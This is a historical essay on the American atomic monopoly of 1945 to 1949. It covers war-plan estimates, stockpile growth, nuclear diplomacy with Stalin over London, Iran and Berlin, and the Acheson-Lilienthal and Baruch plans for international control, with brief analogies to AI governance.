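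On that assumption, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that Soviet industrial capacity would fall by 30 to 40%. The attack might kill 2.7 million of the 28 million people in the target cities and injure another 4 million. Oil refining would suffer most, and aviation fuel would soon run short. But the loss of industry would not be permanent, and the Soviets could repair some of the damage unless further attacks followed.

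The officers did not expect the attack by itself to bring about surrender or seriously weaken the Soviet leaders' control. They thought it would convince most Soviet citizens that their government's propaganda about foreign powers had been right, and make them more willing to fight. The Red Army could still advance quickly into parts of western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though shortages of fuel, aircraft and other supplies would later slow it down. The officers also expected the Soviets to retaliate with whatever weapons of mass destruction they had.

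They still recommended every reasonable effort to be ready to deliver as many bombs as possible. They wrote that no other weapon could do serious damage so quickly to the Soviet capacity for war, and that its early use would reduce Allied casualties in the fighting that followed. They thought the bomb would help the United States win a long war, but that armies, navies and further bombing would have to finish it.

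Their estimates rested on limited intelligence, with little reliable information about the Soviet military stocks that would determine how long the Red Army could keep moving. The Joint Chiefs broadly accepted the conclusions in July 1949 but qualified several of them. They thought the overall figure of 30 to 40% understated the damage to chosen industries such as oil, and they regarded the predictions about morale as informed opinion on a question nobody could settle. They also expected the Soviets to use any weapons of mass destruction they had, whatever the United States did.

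The assumption of perfect delivery probably made the attack look more effective than it would have been. Admiral Louis Denfeld, the head of the navy, had already questioned whether unescorted bombers could get through Soviet defences and find targets whose positions the Americans did not know accurately. He had an interest in saying so, because the navy was competing with the air force for money. But a weapons evaluation group that Forrestal had set up reached similar conclusions about Offtackle in early 1950. According to Battle, it found that the Strategic Air Command could support only a third of the planned flights, and that Soviet defences would destroy about half the bombers by day or a third by night.

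The air force's own leaders also had doubts. According to the National Security Archive, General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force's chief of staff, asked at briefings on Offtackle in 1950 what good it would do to destroy Soviet industry if the Soviets had overrun all of Europe.

These studies help answer a question that divided readers of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whether the United States could have dominated the world by bombing a few Soviet cities and quickly making more bombs. It had nine bombs in 1946 and made four in 1947. In 1949, when it had enough bombs for 70 cities, a committee that assumed every bomb would reach its target still did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. The officers on the committee may have misjudged Soviet morale, and no country had ever faced an attack of that kind. But if they were roughly right, the United States never had a decisive strategic advantage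 during the monopoly.

### Why the force stayed small

The most obvious cause was demobilisation. The air force shrank from 230 groups to 55 by 1947, and only two of those were fit for operations. The specialists who had built and delivered the wartime bombs were leaving. For a time in 1946, technical trouble also seemed likely to force at least part of Hanford to close. Hanford supplied the plutonium for the bombs and the polonium for their initiators, so a closure there would have stopped production of new plutonium bombs.

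Money was short as well. The services wanted $29 billion for the 1950 budget and estimated that just keeping their existing capabilities would cost $23.6 billion. Truman asked Congress for $14.24 billion. Battle writes that Truman feared the appearance of rearmament would provoke the Soviets into war. Air force leaders argued that atomic bombers were the cheapest way to deter an attack because they needed far fewer people than a large army. Truman nevertheless divided the money fairly evenly among the services.

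Civilian custody of the bombs slowed military preparation. The Atomic Energy Commission guarded its information so closely that few officers knew what the weapons could do. The air force was writing plans for bombs it did not hold, without knowing how many there were.

American leaders also thought they had time. Colonel Raymond Franck writes in a foreword to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that the original policy of containing Soviet expansion was supposed to last perhaps 15 years and rested on the expectation that the Soviets were about a decade away from a usable bomb. Under that expectation, the United States would keep its monopoly for most of the period and could rely mainly on diplomacy and economic aid. An official who accepted the CIA's date of mid-1953 for a Soviet bomb had little reason to pay for several hundred American bombs in 1947.

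It is harder to judge how much larger a force the United States could have built. Production rose from four bombs in 1947 to 123 in 1949, in peacetime and under tight budgets, so a government that gave the work higher priority could probably have had a substantial stockpile a year or two sooner. This supports Bostrom's suggestion that the country could have built up its arsenal while it still had a monopoly. But the trouble at Hanford was a real constraint, and more bombs would have been of little use without the aircraft, crews and runways to deliver them.

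### Superiority after the monopoly

The Soviet test removed much of the resistance to building a larger force. The government expanded the production of fission bombs and began to argue about a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to fuse hydrogen nuclei, and it can release hundreds of times more energy than the bombs of 1945.

The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, met from 28 to 30 October 1949 and opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield* describes how the military and members of Congress allied in support of the effort. Truman decided to go ahead with development on 31 January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test.

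The Korean War, which began that June, ended the tight budgets. By 1953 military spending had reached $48 billion, with $21 billion going to the air force. According to Battle, the Strategic Air Command became a highly capable force in 1954, almost five years after the monopoly ended.

The United States built 179 bombs from 1945 to 1949 and 1,537 in the next four years. In 1951 it had 438, while the Soviet Union had only a handful that it could deliver. Hydrogen bombs then raised the power of the stockpile much faster than its size. Between 1953 and 1955 the number of weapons roughly doubled, to 2,422, but their total power grew about fortyfold, to 2,880 megatons. Total power peaked at about 20,500 megatons in 1960. The number of weapons peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the NNSA, the agency that maintains the American stockpile.

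American atomic power therefore grew fastest after the Soviet Union tested a bomb. In 1953 the United States held 1,169 bombs and could have done far more damage than at any time during the monopoly, but by then the Soviet Union was also producing atomic bombs in quantity.

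## Using the monopoly in diplomacy

Even a small and unready atomic force might have been worth having if fear of it changed what the Soviet Union did. A threat can deter an opponent from doing something, such as invading western Europe, or compel it to do something unwelcome, such as withdrawing an army. Specialists in coercion call the second compellence, and it is usually harder than deterrence, partly because the opponent has to give way in public. In 1945 several American officials hoped the bomb would help them compel the Soviets, but it got them very little.

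### What Byrnes and Stimson expected

In May 1945 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, compared the American position to a royal straight flush, because the Soviets needed American industry and the United States would soon have a unique weapon. James Byrnes became secretary of state that July. The political scientist Mark Bell writes in *The Foundations of a New World Order* that Byrnes thought the bomb might let the United States dictate terms at the end of the war and make the Soviets "more manageable" over eastern Europe.

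Gar Alperovitz drew heavily on Stimson's diary for *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), in which he argued that the bomb shaped American policy towards Moscow before it existed. In his account, Truman put off a confrontation over eastern Europe until he knew whether the bomb worked, and then took a harder line. Alperovitz also argued, in the most disputed part of his case, that Truman used the bomb on Japan largely to impress the Soviets. According to Bell, most scholars think Truman's main aim was to make Japan surrender, although he knew about the diplomatic advantages and wanted them. The diaries and memoranda are good evidence of what American officials hoped for, but not of how Stalin reacted.

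Stimson soon changed his mind. In the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of 11 September 1945, he wrote that the United States could not use the bomb as a direct lever to make the Soviet system freer. He warned that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only increase Soviet distrust. Byrnes wanted to wait and, according to minutes published by the State Department, had begged Stimson not to recommend that the president discuss consulting other countries about atomic energy in his coming message.

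The Soviets had just backed down over occupying part of Japan. On 16 August Stalin asked Truman for an occupation zone there, and Truman refused. On 27 August the Soviet military forbade its ships and aircraft to go near Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, to avoid conflict with the allies. The bomb may have contributed to this, but the Soviets would also have had to land troops by sea in a country that American forces were about to occupy.

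### London, September 1945

The foreign ministers of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China met in London on 11 September to prepare peace treaties with Germany's former allies. Byrnes refused to discuss treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until their pro-Soviet governments had brought in other parties. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted the Americans to recognise those governments as they were. He also wanted a share in controlling Japan and a Soviet trusteeship over Tripolitania, in western Libya.

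Byrnes made no atomic threat, and the closest he came was a joke that his aide Walter Brown recorded in a diary. Molotov asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes replied that southerners carried their artillery in their pockets and that he would use the bomb if Molotov did not stop stalling.

Stalin directed Molotov from Moscow by telegram. *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…* (Pechatnov, 1999) contains long extracts from these messages. On 12 September Stalin told Molotov to make no concessions on Romania, and the next day he added that they need not fear a meeting that ended without major decisions. He was furious that Molotov had let France and China join in discussing all the treaties, and on 21 September he ordered Molotov to reverse this. Molotov did so, and work on the treaties stopped. Truman and the British prime minister then appealed directly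 to Stalin. Stalin replied to Truman that he had just heard from Molotov and supported his position, without mentioning that he had ordered it.

As an inducement, Byrnes also offered a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for 20 to 25 years. Stalin suspected a trick to give the United States an equal say in Europe and to distract attention from Japan. In a telegram to Molotov on 26 September, he called it the height of arrogance that the British and Americans would not even discuss a control council for Japan. The next day he demanded "complete adamancy" and wrote that a failed conference would be a failure for Byrnes. Molotov was slightly more flexible, and on 28 September he telegraphed Stalin to propose a deal if the Americans gave way on either Japan or the Balkans.

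By the end of the conference, the Western side was looking for a way out of the deadlock. On 2 October Molotov telegraphed Stalin that the British had offered to send a new envoy to Romania and Bulgaria and to recognise their governments if the envoy reported favourably. The conference broke up without even a communiqué. Byrnes then proposed a meeting in Moscow without France and China, as Stalin had wanted. There, in December, he accepted small changes to the two governments, which opened the way to recognising them. The Soviets accepted a broader peace conference and a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Truman thought Byrnes had conceded too much.

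The London meeting is the clearest evidence that the monopoly did not make Stalin more willing to concede, but it is harder to show that the monopoly made him less willing. Pechatnov argues that Stalin was deliberately tough to devalue the American bomb, but none of the London telegrams he prints mentions the bomb. Stalin also had ample reason to hold on to Romania and Bulgaria regardless of the bomb. On 9 December, looking back at the autumn, he wrote that the Soviets would achieve nothing serious with the United States and Britain if they gave in to intimidation. He meant pressure in general, though he may well have had the bomb in mind.

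### Iran, 1946

Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the war and were due to leave by 2 March 1946, but they stayed. Iran took the matter to the new United Nations with American support, and by May the troops had gone. Truman claimed after leaving office that a threat to use the bomb had forced them out, but historians have found no record of such a threat. Bell cites Truman's claim as evidence of the bargaining power that nuclear weapons gave the Americans.

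The Soviets had other reasons to leave. In early April they signed an agreement with the Iranian government for a joint oil company, so they could believe they were getting something in return. On 8 May Stalin wrote to the leader of the Soviet-backed government in Iranian Azerbaijan that keeping troops in Iran weakened the Soviet case against British and American troops in other countries. The historian Natalia Yegorova published the letter in 1996. Stalin was writing to a disappointed client, so he may have left out any fear of the United States. But the letter dates from the time, whereas Truman's claim is a later recollection.

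Stalin's later conduct is better evidence of caution. When Iran's parliament refused to ratify the oil agreement in 1947, he did not send the troops back. He behaved similarly towards Turkey. In August 1946 the Soviet Union demanded a revision of the treaty governing the Turkish Straits and moved modest forces in the region. Truman told his advisers that he would follow a policy of resistance "to the end". After Turkey rejected the demand with American and British support, the Soviets let the matter drop. In both cases Stalin gave up something he wanted but could do without.

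### Berlin, 1948 to 1949

Germany was much more important to Stalin. In June 1948 the United States, Britain and France agreed to create a West German state and introduced a new currency in their zones. The Soviets responded by blockading western Berlin. On 3 August Stalin told the Western ambassadors that he wanted to discuss the whole German question, not only the currency. He hoped either to stop the new state or to push the Western powers out of the city.

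In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of his book *Tempting Fate*, the political scientist Paul Avey finds it odd that the Soviets did not put off the Berlin crisis, since they would soon have had their own bomb. He argues that delay seemed worse to them. Molotov said on the eve of the blockade that losing in Germany would mean having lost the last war.

The Americans then sent their only deliberate atomic signal of the monopoly years. On 15 July they announced that they would send sixty B-29 bombers to Britain, and the aircraft arrived by the end of the month. None of them could carry an atomic bomb, but Bell writes that the government described them as atomic-capable. It also placed on 24-hour alert the B-29s in the United States that could carry the bomb, according to Bell. Avey thinks the Americans made little effort to use the deployment as a threat, and that the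 Soviets probably knew the aircraft had no atomic capability.

The B-29s had no visible effect on the blockade, which continued for more than nine months after they arrived. Stalin lifted it after the airlift showed that the Western powers could supply the city indefinitely. In return he got only another meeting of foreign ministers, at which the Soviets confirmed Western access to Berlin. He also failed to prevent the creation of West Germany.

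### Whether the monopoly made Stalin cautious

The Soviets could have made the blockade much tighter. They did not attack the airlift or jam its radars, and their officers kept working with Western officers at the centre that managed flights into the city. They also let a lot of food and coal reach the western sectors from the surrounding Soviet zone. The Soviet forces in Germany were far stronger than the two American divisions there, but Victor Gobarev, who reviewed Russian archives, found that the Soviet forces had no orders to prepare an attack.

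*Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) offers a theory that would explain this restraint. A country without atomic bombs can still challenge one that has them if using the bombs would do the owner more harm than good. A weak challenger has a lot of freedom because it threatens nothing that would justify an atomic attack. The more damage a challenger's army could do, the more reason the owner has to use the bomb, so a strong challenger has to be more careful. The Soviet Union had an army that could overrun western Europe, so it kept its challenge small. It put pressure on isolated West Berlin, where the Americans would have had to fire first, and accepted defeat when that failed.

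Avey admits there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American atomic response when making decisions about Berlin. Few Soviet documents on those decisions are available, so he relies on American records, on historians who have used Russian sources, and on how well Soviet behaviour fits his theory. His evidence that Soviet leaders feared the bomb in general is much stronger. Stalin reportedly told his scientists after Hiroshima that the balance had been broken. Andrei Gromyko, a senior Soviet diplomat, recalled that the thought of even 10 or 15 American bombs alarmed the General Staff. On 30 June 1948, six days after the blockade began and before the B-29s were announced, the Soviet leadership approved new air defences centred on Moscow.

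That date also helps explain why sending the B-29s achieved so little. Soviet leaders already expected the United States to use atomic bombs in a war, so they learned nothing new from the deployment.

In public, Soviet leaders pretended to be indifferent to the bomb. In September 1946 Stalin told an interviewer that atomic bombs could frighten only people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. Molotov went further, declaring in a speech reported in Time's *Atomic Age* that the secret of the bomb had long since ceased to exist. Stalin behaved differently in private. Pechatnov recounts that at a Kremlin reception in December 1945, Molotov jokingly asked the American scientist James Conant to produce a bomb from his waistcoat pocket. Stalin cut him off and said that the subject was too serious for jokes.

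Stalin's fear of the bomb is hard to separate from his fear of any war with the United States. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people by 1945 and was still rebuilding, while the American economy was several times larger. Stalin might have avoided shooting down transport aircraft over Berlin even if Hiroshima had never happened. In early 1950, after the monopoly had ended, he approved a North Korean invasion of the South that he had refused to back in 1949, which gives Avey some support. But by then the communists had won in China and American troops had left South Korea, so the Soviet bomb was at most one reason among several.

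Holloway concludes that the monopoly probably made the Soviets more restrained in using force, because they feared a war, and also less willing to compromise, because they feared looking weak. This fits the record better than the idea that the bomb simply strengthened or weakened the American position. It is also compatible with Alperovitz's account of American hopes, since Byrnes could have expected the bomb to help him bargain in London and then found that it made bargaining harder.

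### Why the bomb won so few concessions

The Americans' diplomatic aims were not important enough to them to justify an atomic war. Few Americans would have supported destroying Soviet cities to get opposition politicians into the Romanian cabinet, and Stalin could see this. In November 1945, Byrnes even publicly denied that the United States was using the bomb as a threat. He gave up little leverage by doing so, since the threat would have been hard to believe.

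Soviet troops were also already in the countries under dispute. Bombing Moscow could not by itself have put a different government in Bucharest. Carrying out a threat to bomb would have meant fighting a war in which the Americans expected to lose most of continental Europe, within about six months by one official estimate of 1948. The balance of ground forces was so poor that George Marshall, who succeeded Byrnes, asked the secretary of defense to keep the details from the public to avoid demoralising the Europeans.

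The stockpile was also small, as Moscow probably knew, and Truman was visibly reluctant to use it. In September 1948 he approved a policy of being ready to use atomic weapons in a war, but told Forrestal he prayed he would never have to decide to use them. The following month the Joint Chiefs advised against going to war over Berlin.

Delay also helped Stalin. In the autumn of 1945, Time magazine described the Western powers as holding two "melting assets": armies that their voters wanted home and an atomic secret that they could not keep forever. A government in that position can gain by pressing its demands early, but its opponent can gain by stalling, as Molotov did in London.

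### Studies of nuclear coercion

Political scientists have tried to establish whether these years were typical. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann collected more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded something of another under threat of force. After controlling statistically for other differences, such as conventional strength, they found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to get what they demanded. They argue that a threat works best when the state making it could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without suffering much for it. Nuclear weapons are useless for seizing territory, and a state that used them would suffer greatly for it. The American demands over Romania and Bulgaria fit this explanation well.

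Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable view of nuclear threats in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 52 observations from crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. His sample therefore excludes the monopoly years. Applying his result to 1945 to 1949 assumes that an advantage of 50 bombs to none works like an advantage of 500 to 50. It might work better, because the opponent cannot retaliate in kind. But the Americans of 1948 had no Soviet bomb to fear, whereas in a crisis between nuclear states both sides usually fear escalation to nuclear war.

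Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal studied crises in which only one side had the bomb. Avey reports that they found the nuclear side tended to prevail, and to do so quickly. They counted it as prevailing if it won concessions or if its opponent dropped a demand. By that definition the United States prevailed in the Berlin crisis, but doing so took almost eleven months, and the airlift probably contributed more than the bomb.

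Having the bomb has not reliably prevented wars either. Avey counts 16 wars between 1945 and 2010 in which only one side had nuclear weapons, and 19 in which neither did. These totals are weak evidence of how likely either kind of war was, because they don't account for how many pairs of countries might have fought. They do show that countries without the bomb have often been willing to fight one that has it.

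All these studies give averages, mostly drawn from later decades, when a state without nuclear weapons was often much weaker than its nuclear opponent or could look to another nuclear power for protection. The Soviet Union of the late 1940s had no such protector, but it had the strongest army in Europe. The United States also made almost no explicit atomic threats during the monopoly, so there are hardly any cases to count. If Stalin avoided a challenge because he feared the bomb, none of the samples would include it, because no crisis would have taken place.

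### What the bomb allowed the Americans to do

This last problem makes it very hard to judge whether the monopoly deterred a Soviet invasion of western Europe. According to Avey, few senior American officials thought the Soviets would deliberately start a war. They worried more that one might begin by accident or miscalculation. If Stalin never intended to invade, the bomb did not stop him, although it may have made him more careful not to stumble into a war.

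The effect on American policy is easier to trace. Bell argues that the bomb let the United States take on commitments to Europe while sending most of its soldiers home. The American military shrank from over 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. Without the bomb, Truman would have had to keep a much larger army or promise the Europeans less. In 1948 the National Security Council said that whatever security western Europe felt came largely from American possession of the bomb.

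Forrestal explained this reasoning to the Senate in 1947. He wrote that the armed forces were smaller than their commanders thought safe, but that the bomb, the navy and American industry offset much of the risk. He called the time before any rival could attack the United States with weapons of mass destruction "our years of opportunity". Keeping the military budget low during those years left more money for rebuilding western Europe through the Marshall Plan, which cost about $130 billion in 2016 prices.

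## Offering the monopoly for international control

The Americans won few concessions by using the bomb as a threat, but they could also offer to give it up. From 1944, scientists and officials proposed trading the monopoly for limits that would bind every country, including the United States. Truman's government took a version of this idea to the United Nations in June 1946, but by the end of the year the talks had in effect failed.

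### From Bohr's memorandum to the Moscow conference

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union before the bomb existed. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and urged both to tell Stalin about the project and start negotiating. In a memorandum that July he warned of an arms race and called for a full exchange of information. He did not explain how anyone would check that countries kept their promises, or what would happen to the bombs and plants. Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made an impact. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, write that he had mainly made Roosevelt think Bohr might be a security risk.

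Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who helped run American wartime science, advised Stimson in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. They proposed sharing scientific information, keeping only military and manufacturing details secret, and having an international body inspect every country. The monopoly lasted almost exactly four years, so their forecast was more accurate than nearly all the later ones.

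In late 1944 and early 1945, Stimson hoped the Soviets might liberalise their government in return for information about the bomb. By September 1945 he had dropped that condition and suggested a covenant, without safeguards or penalties, in which the great powers would promise not to use atomic energy for war. His memorandum was so unclear that some of the officials who discussed it that month thought he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb.

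In November Bush drew up a plan to be carried out in stages. A United Nations agency would begin by spreading scientific information and would then inspect every country's mines and plants. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. Byrnes, who had found the bomb little help in London, adopted a modified version and took it to Moscow in December. He left out key passages about the stages. The omission upset Truman, and Byrnes had to put them back. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly authorised the commission on atomic energy that the Soviets had accepted in Moscow.

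### A world authority that owned the mines and plants

Byrnes still had no detailed policy for the commission to discuss. On 7 January, according to the Department of State's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), he appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to write one. The committee enlisted five consultants, led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government agency that built dams and sold electricity. Oppenheimer was the leading physicist among them.

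The reactors and enrichment plants a country might want for atomic power could also supply bombs. If countries kept such plants and merely promised not to misuse them, inspectors would have to work out what each owner intended. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard, Oppenheimer, Thomas and colleagues, 1946) concluded that inspection alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons. It argued that it is much easier to find a plant that should not exist than to detect the illegal use of a legal one.

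They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Countries could do most kinds of research, and they could run small reactors and certain power reactors with fuel leased from the authority. But any uranium mine or enrichment plant in national hands would be illegal whatever its purpose, so its existence alone would serve as a warning. A government trying to build a bomb in secret would have to hide every step from the ore onwards, and the consultants thought nobody could hide an effort on that scale.

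The authority would also do its own research, including research on explosives. The consultants wanted it to know more than any government, so it could extend the list of dangerous activities after new discoveries. They also thought it would keep capable staff more easily if it did original research than if it only inspected other people's work.

They did not claim that the authority could stop a determined country from seizing the plants on its own soil. The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that no seizure would bring a great advantage. Other countries would know from a seizure that the country was preparing for war, and they could take over the plants on their own territory. The plan therefore offered protection against a surprise attack but could not guarantee that nobody would ever build a bomb again.

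The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding another isotope that would make it unusable in bombs and that chemists could not separate out. They admitted that a country with large and complex plants might still remove it. Doubts spread quickly, as the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press statement of 9 April, shows. The department had published the plan on 28 March, and within two weeks Groves had to call together Manhattan Project scientists to discuss how much safety denaturing would provide. Zaidi and Dafoe call the idea misguided. Without denaturing, power reactors could not safely have stayed in national hands, and the authority would have had to own much more of the industry.

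The plan also depended on there being little civilian atomic industry in 1946. An enrichment plant was suspicious because almost nobody had an ordinary reason to build one. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI, by contrast, is already in commercial use around the world, so a large data centre would not be a warning sign in itself.

### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko proposed

In March 1946 Truman appointed Bernard Baruch to represent the United States on the new commission. Baruch was a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, and he assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that he would not agree to any disclosures without safeguards. Wu (1972) writes in *The Baruch Plan* that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's plan. He chose his colleagues mainly from banking. Acheson's committee and the consultants declined to stay on under him, partly because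 they wanted to be free to criticise his policy.

Baruch presented his own version on 14 June 1946. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, presented a very different proposal.

| | Consultants | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The authority owns and runs them | Companies or states may run them under the authority's control | No international ownership |
| Dangerous plants | The authority owns and runs them | The authority owns or manages them | No international ownership |
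| Punishment | None specified | Swift and certain, with no veto | Under each country's own laws, and the Security Council's veto stays |
| American bombs | Given up late, on a timetable to be negotiated | Given up once control is working | Destroyed within three months |

Baruch cared most about punishment. Each of the five permanent members of the Security Council can veto its decisions, so a great power that broke the agreement could have blocked any action against itself. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in such cases, and the punishments he had in mind included atomic attack.

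Baruch's critics, among them Acheson and Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, thought the veto hardly mattered. If a great power started building bombs, the other countries could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council had voted, and a vote would not help them if they were unwilling to fight. By then Baruch had stressed the veto so much in public that he had little room to compromise. The Soviets had a better reason to care about the veto, because the United States and its allies had most of the votes in the United Nations.

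Gromyko wanted to start with a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Two committees would then work out how to exchange scientific information and how to make sure countries complied. Joseph Nogee, whose book on Soviet policy Wu quotes, thought the proposal was a statement of principles rather than a plan, and deliberately vague about control. Historians cited by Zaidi and Dafoe believe the Soviets never expected the Americans to accept it.

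### Which side would give up its protection first

The American and Soviet proposals called for the same exchange in opposite orders. The Americans had bombs and the plants to make more, while the Soviets had a large army in Europe and secrecy, since the Americans did not know where Soviet mines and laboratories were or how far the Soviet project had got.

Under Baruch's plan, the authority would begin by surveying uranium, including Soviet uranium, while the United States went on making bombs. If the Americans then withdrew, they would still have their weapons and would know where the Soviet mines were. The survey would have corrected the ore figures that misled the CIA, and it could have served as a list of targets. In July 1946 Wallace complained to Truman that the Soviets had only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. The United States was asking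 the Soviets to reveal both before it decided whether to continue with the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this arrangement as a hidden American veto.

Baruch did not invent this order, although they treat the survey as one of his changes. Barnard and colleagues had already made control of raw materials the authority's first job in their chapter on the transition. They also reassured American readers that the United States would be in a "favorable position" if the plan collapsed along the way, because its plants would still be on American soil. The main difference from Baruch's plan is that the consultants left most of the remaining timetable to negotiation.

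The sequence Gromyko proposed was just as one-sided. The United States would have had to destroy its bombs within three months, while it was still relying on them to offset the Red Army and before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building their own.

Smaller steps might have made the exchange more even, and the State Department's draft for Moscow had allowed one stage to begin before the previous one was complete. But some concessions, such as revealing a reactor's location to a rival, cannot be reversed, whereas a country that destroys a bomb can build another.

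American knowledge was also hard to trade. The consultants thought early disclosures of theory might speed up a rival's project by a year or so, or perhaps not at all, and they presented these disclosures as a real sacrifice. But much of what the Americans offered to reveal was worth little to Stalin, whose spies had already supplied the design of the plutonium bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe think this conflict went deeper than the wording of either plan. They find it hard to imagine monitoring thorough enough to satisfy the Americans that would not have looked like a mortal threat to Soviet leaders, because it would have opened up the Soviet Union to foreigners. This argument is strong for 1946, when the Soviets had no bombs and secrecy was one of their few protections against an attack on their atomic project, but it became weaker once they could retaliate.

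### The votes from 1946 to 1949

Gromyko rejected the American proposals in July 1946, as a whole and in their separate parts. He said inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. The commission then asked its scientific committee whether control was technically possible, and in October the committee reported that it saw no scientific reason to think it impossible. The committee got most of its information from the Smyth Report and the consultants' report. The Soviet member called this evidence limited and incomplete.

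On 31 December the commission sent its first report, based largely on the American plan, to the Security Council. Ten members had voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland had abstained. Baruch and his staff then resigned. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the American government had lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946 and was negotiating only for propaganda. They think the Soviets wanted both propaganda and information.

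The Security Council could not agree and returned the problem to the commission in March 1947. The Soviets proposed twelve amendments, which the commission did not accept. The Soviets were willing to allow periodic inspections of declared plants, but not permanent inspectors, and their proposals included almost nothing about finding secret plants. The other members spent much of the year on details, such as when an inspector would need a warrant and how to distribute plants so that no country gained a military advantage. These details made little difference to Gromyko, who had called the whole idea of international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable".

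The second report, in September 1947, again received ten votes in favour. This time the Soviet Union voted against it and only Poland abstained. The Security Council decided not to consider it. In its third report, on 17 May 1948, the commission admitted that it was deadlocked and asked to suspend its work. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly approved the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but the resolution was not binding.

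The assembly insisted that the talks continue, and they dragged on until November 1949, more than two months after the first Soviet test. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952, according to the forum post *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*.

### Why the negotiations failed

Stalin would probably have refused any plan the Americans could have offered. He had committed himself to a Soviet bomb in August 1945, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Some forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. That is a late recollection by someone who had argued the Soviet case, but it matches what the Soviet government did in 1946, when it ordered two bombs and started a reactor while its delegates called for a ban.

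Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Many Americans were in no hurry to give them up. Groves believed that the United States could do so only after the world had outlawed war and could enforce the ban, which he did not expect. Baruch thought America could get what it wanted by insisting, because "we've got it and they haven't" (quoted in Williams, *The Quick and the Dead*, 2005).

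In a study for the research organisation RAND, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) put more weight on these American terms. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to Hatz (2025) in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, their lesson for AI is that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead.

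Soviet complaints at the time support their reading. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that the international authority would really be American. These objections were reasonable, but they do not show that Stalin would have accepted fairer terms. The Americans could have tested whether he would by offering to stop making bombs during the talks. They built only eleven in 1946 and 1947, so a pause would have made little military difference, although Congress would probably have objected.

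Domestic politics further reduced the already small chance of an agreement. Truman chose Baruch largely to satisfy Congress and conservative opinion, and soon regretted it. American scientists, the main lobby for international control, spent much of 1946 campaigning instead for civilian control of the US atomic programme. News of a Soviet spy ring that February also made it harder to argue for sharing information.

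Forecasts of how long the monopoly would last probably mattered as well. Bush and Conant expected other countries to catch up in about four years and wanted to share information. Groves, who spoke of up to twenty years, wanted to keep the bomb. People may have chosen forecasts that suited their policies, but believing the monopoly would last still made it look too valuable to trade. An official who had known in June 1946 that the Soviets would test a bomb in little more than three years would have had less to lose by offering better terms.

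Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think better-informed and better-organised policymaking would probably not have saved the talks. Success would have required something as drastic as a Soviet Union content with junior status, two sides of roughly equal strength, or leaders far more afraid of an arms race. They also mention a historian's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

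They rely mostly on published histories, especially Gregg Herken's *The Winning Weapon*, and acknowledge that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Their conclusion is most convincing about Stalin. It is harder to say whether American reluctance alone would have prevented a deal, because the Soviets never accepted thorough inspection, so Truman never had to choose between an agreement and his bombs.

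### Why non-proliferation came later

The United States could instead have tried to keep its own bombs and forbid everyone else to build any. It had no way to impose such a rule on the Soviet Union short of war, which some Americans advocated. Baruch's threat of "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" had the same problem. It might have been credible against a small country, but carrying it out against the Soviet Union would have meant fighting the largest army in Europe with a handful of bombs.

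A treaty to stop the spread of atomic weapons came only in 1968. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the United States and the Soviet Union saw that many more countries might soon build bombs and tacitly cooperated to prevent it. Serious negotiations began in Geneva in 1965. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that had already tested nuclear weapons agreed not to share the technology, and the other signatories agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957 with much weaker powers than the authority the consultants had proposed, would check that the second group complied. The countries with bombs promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

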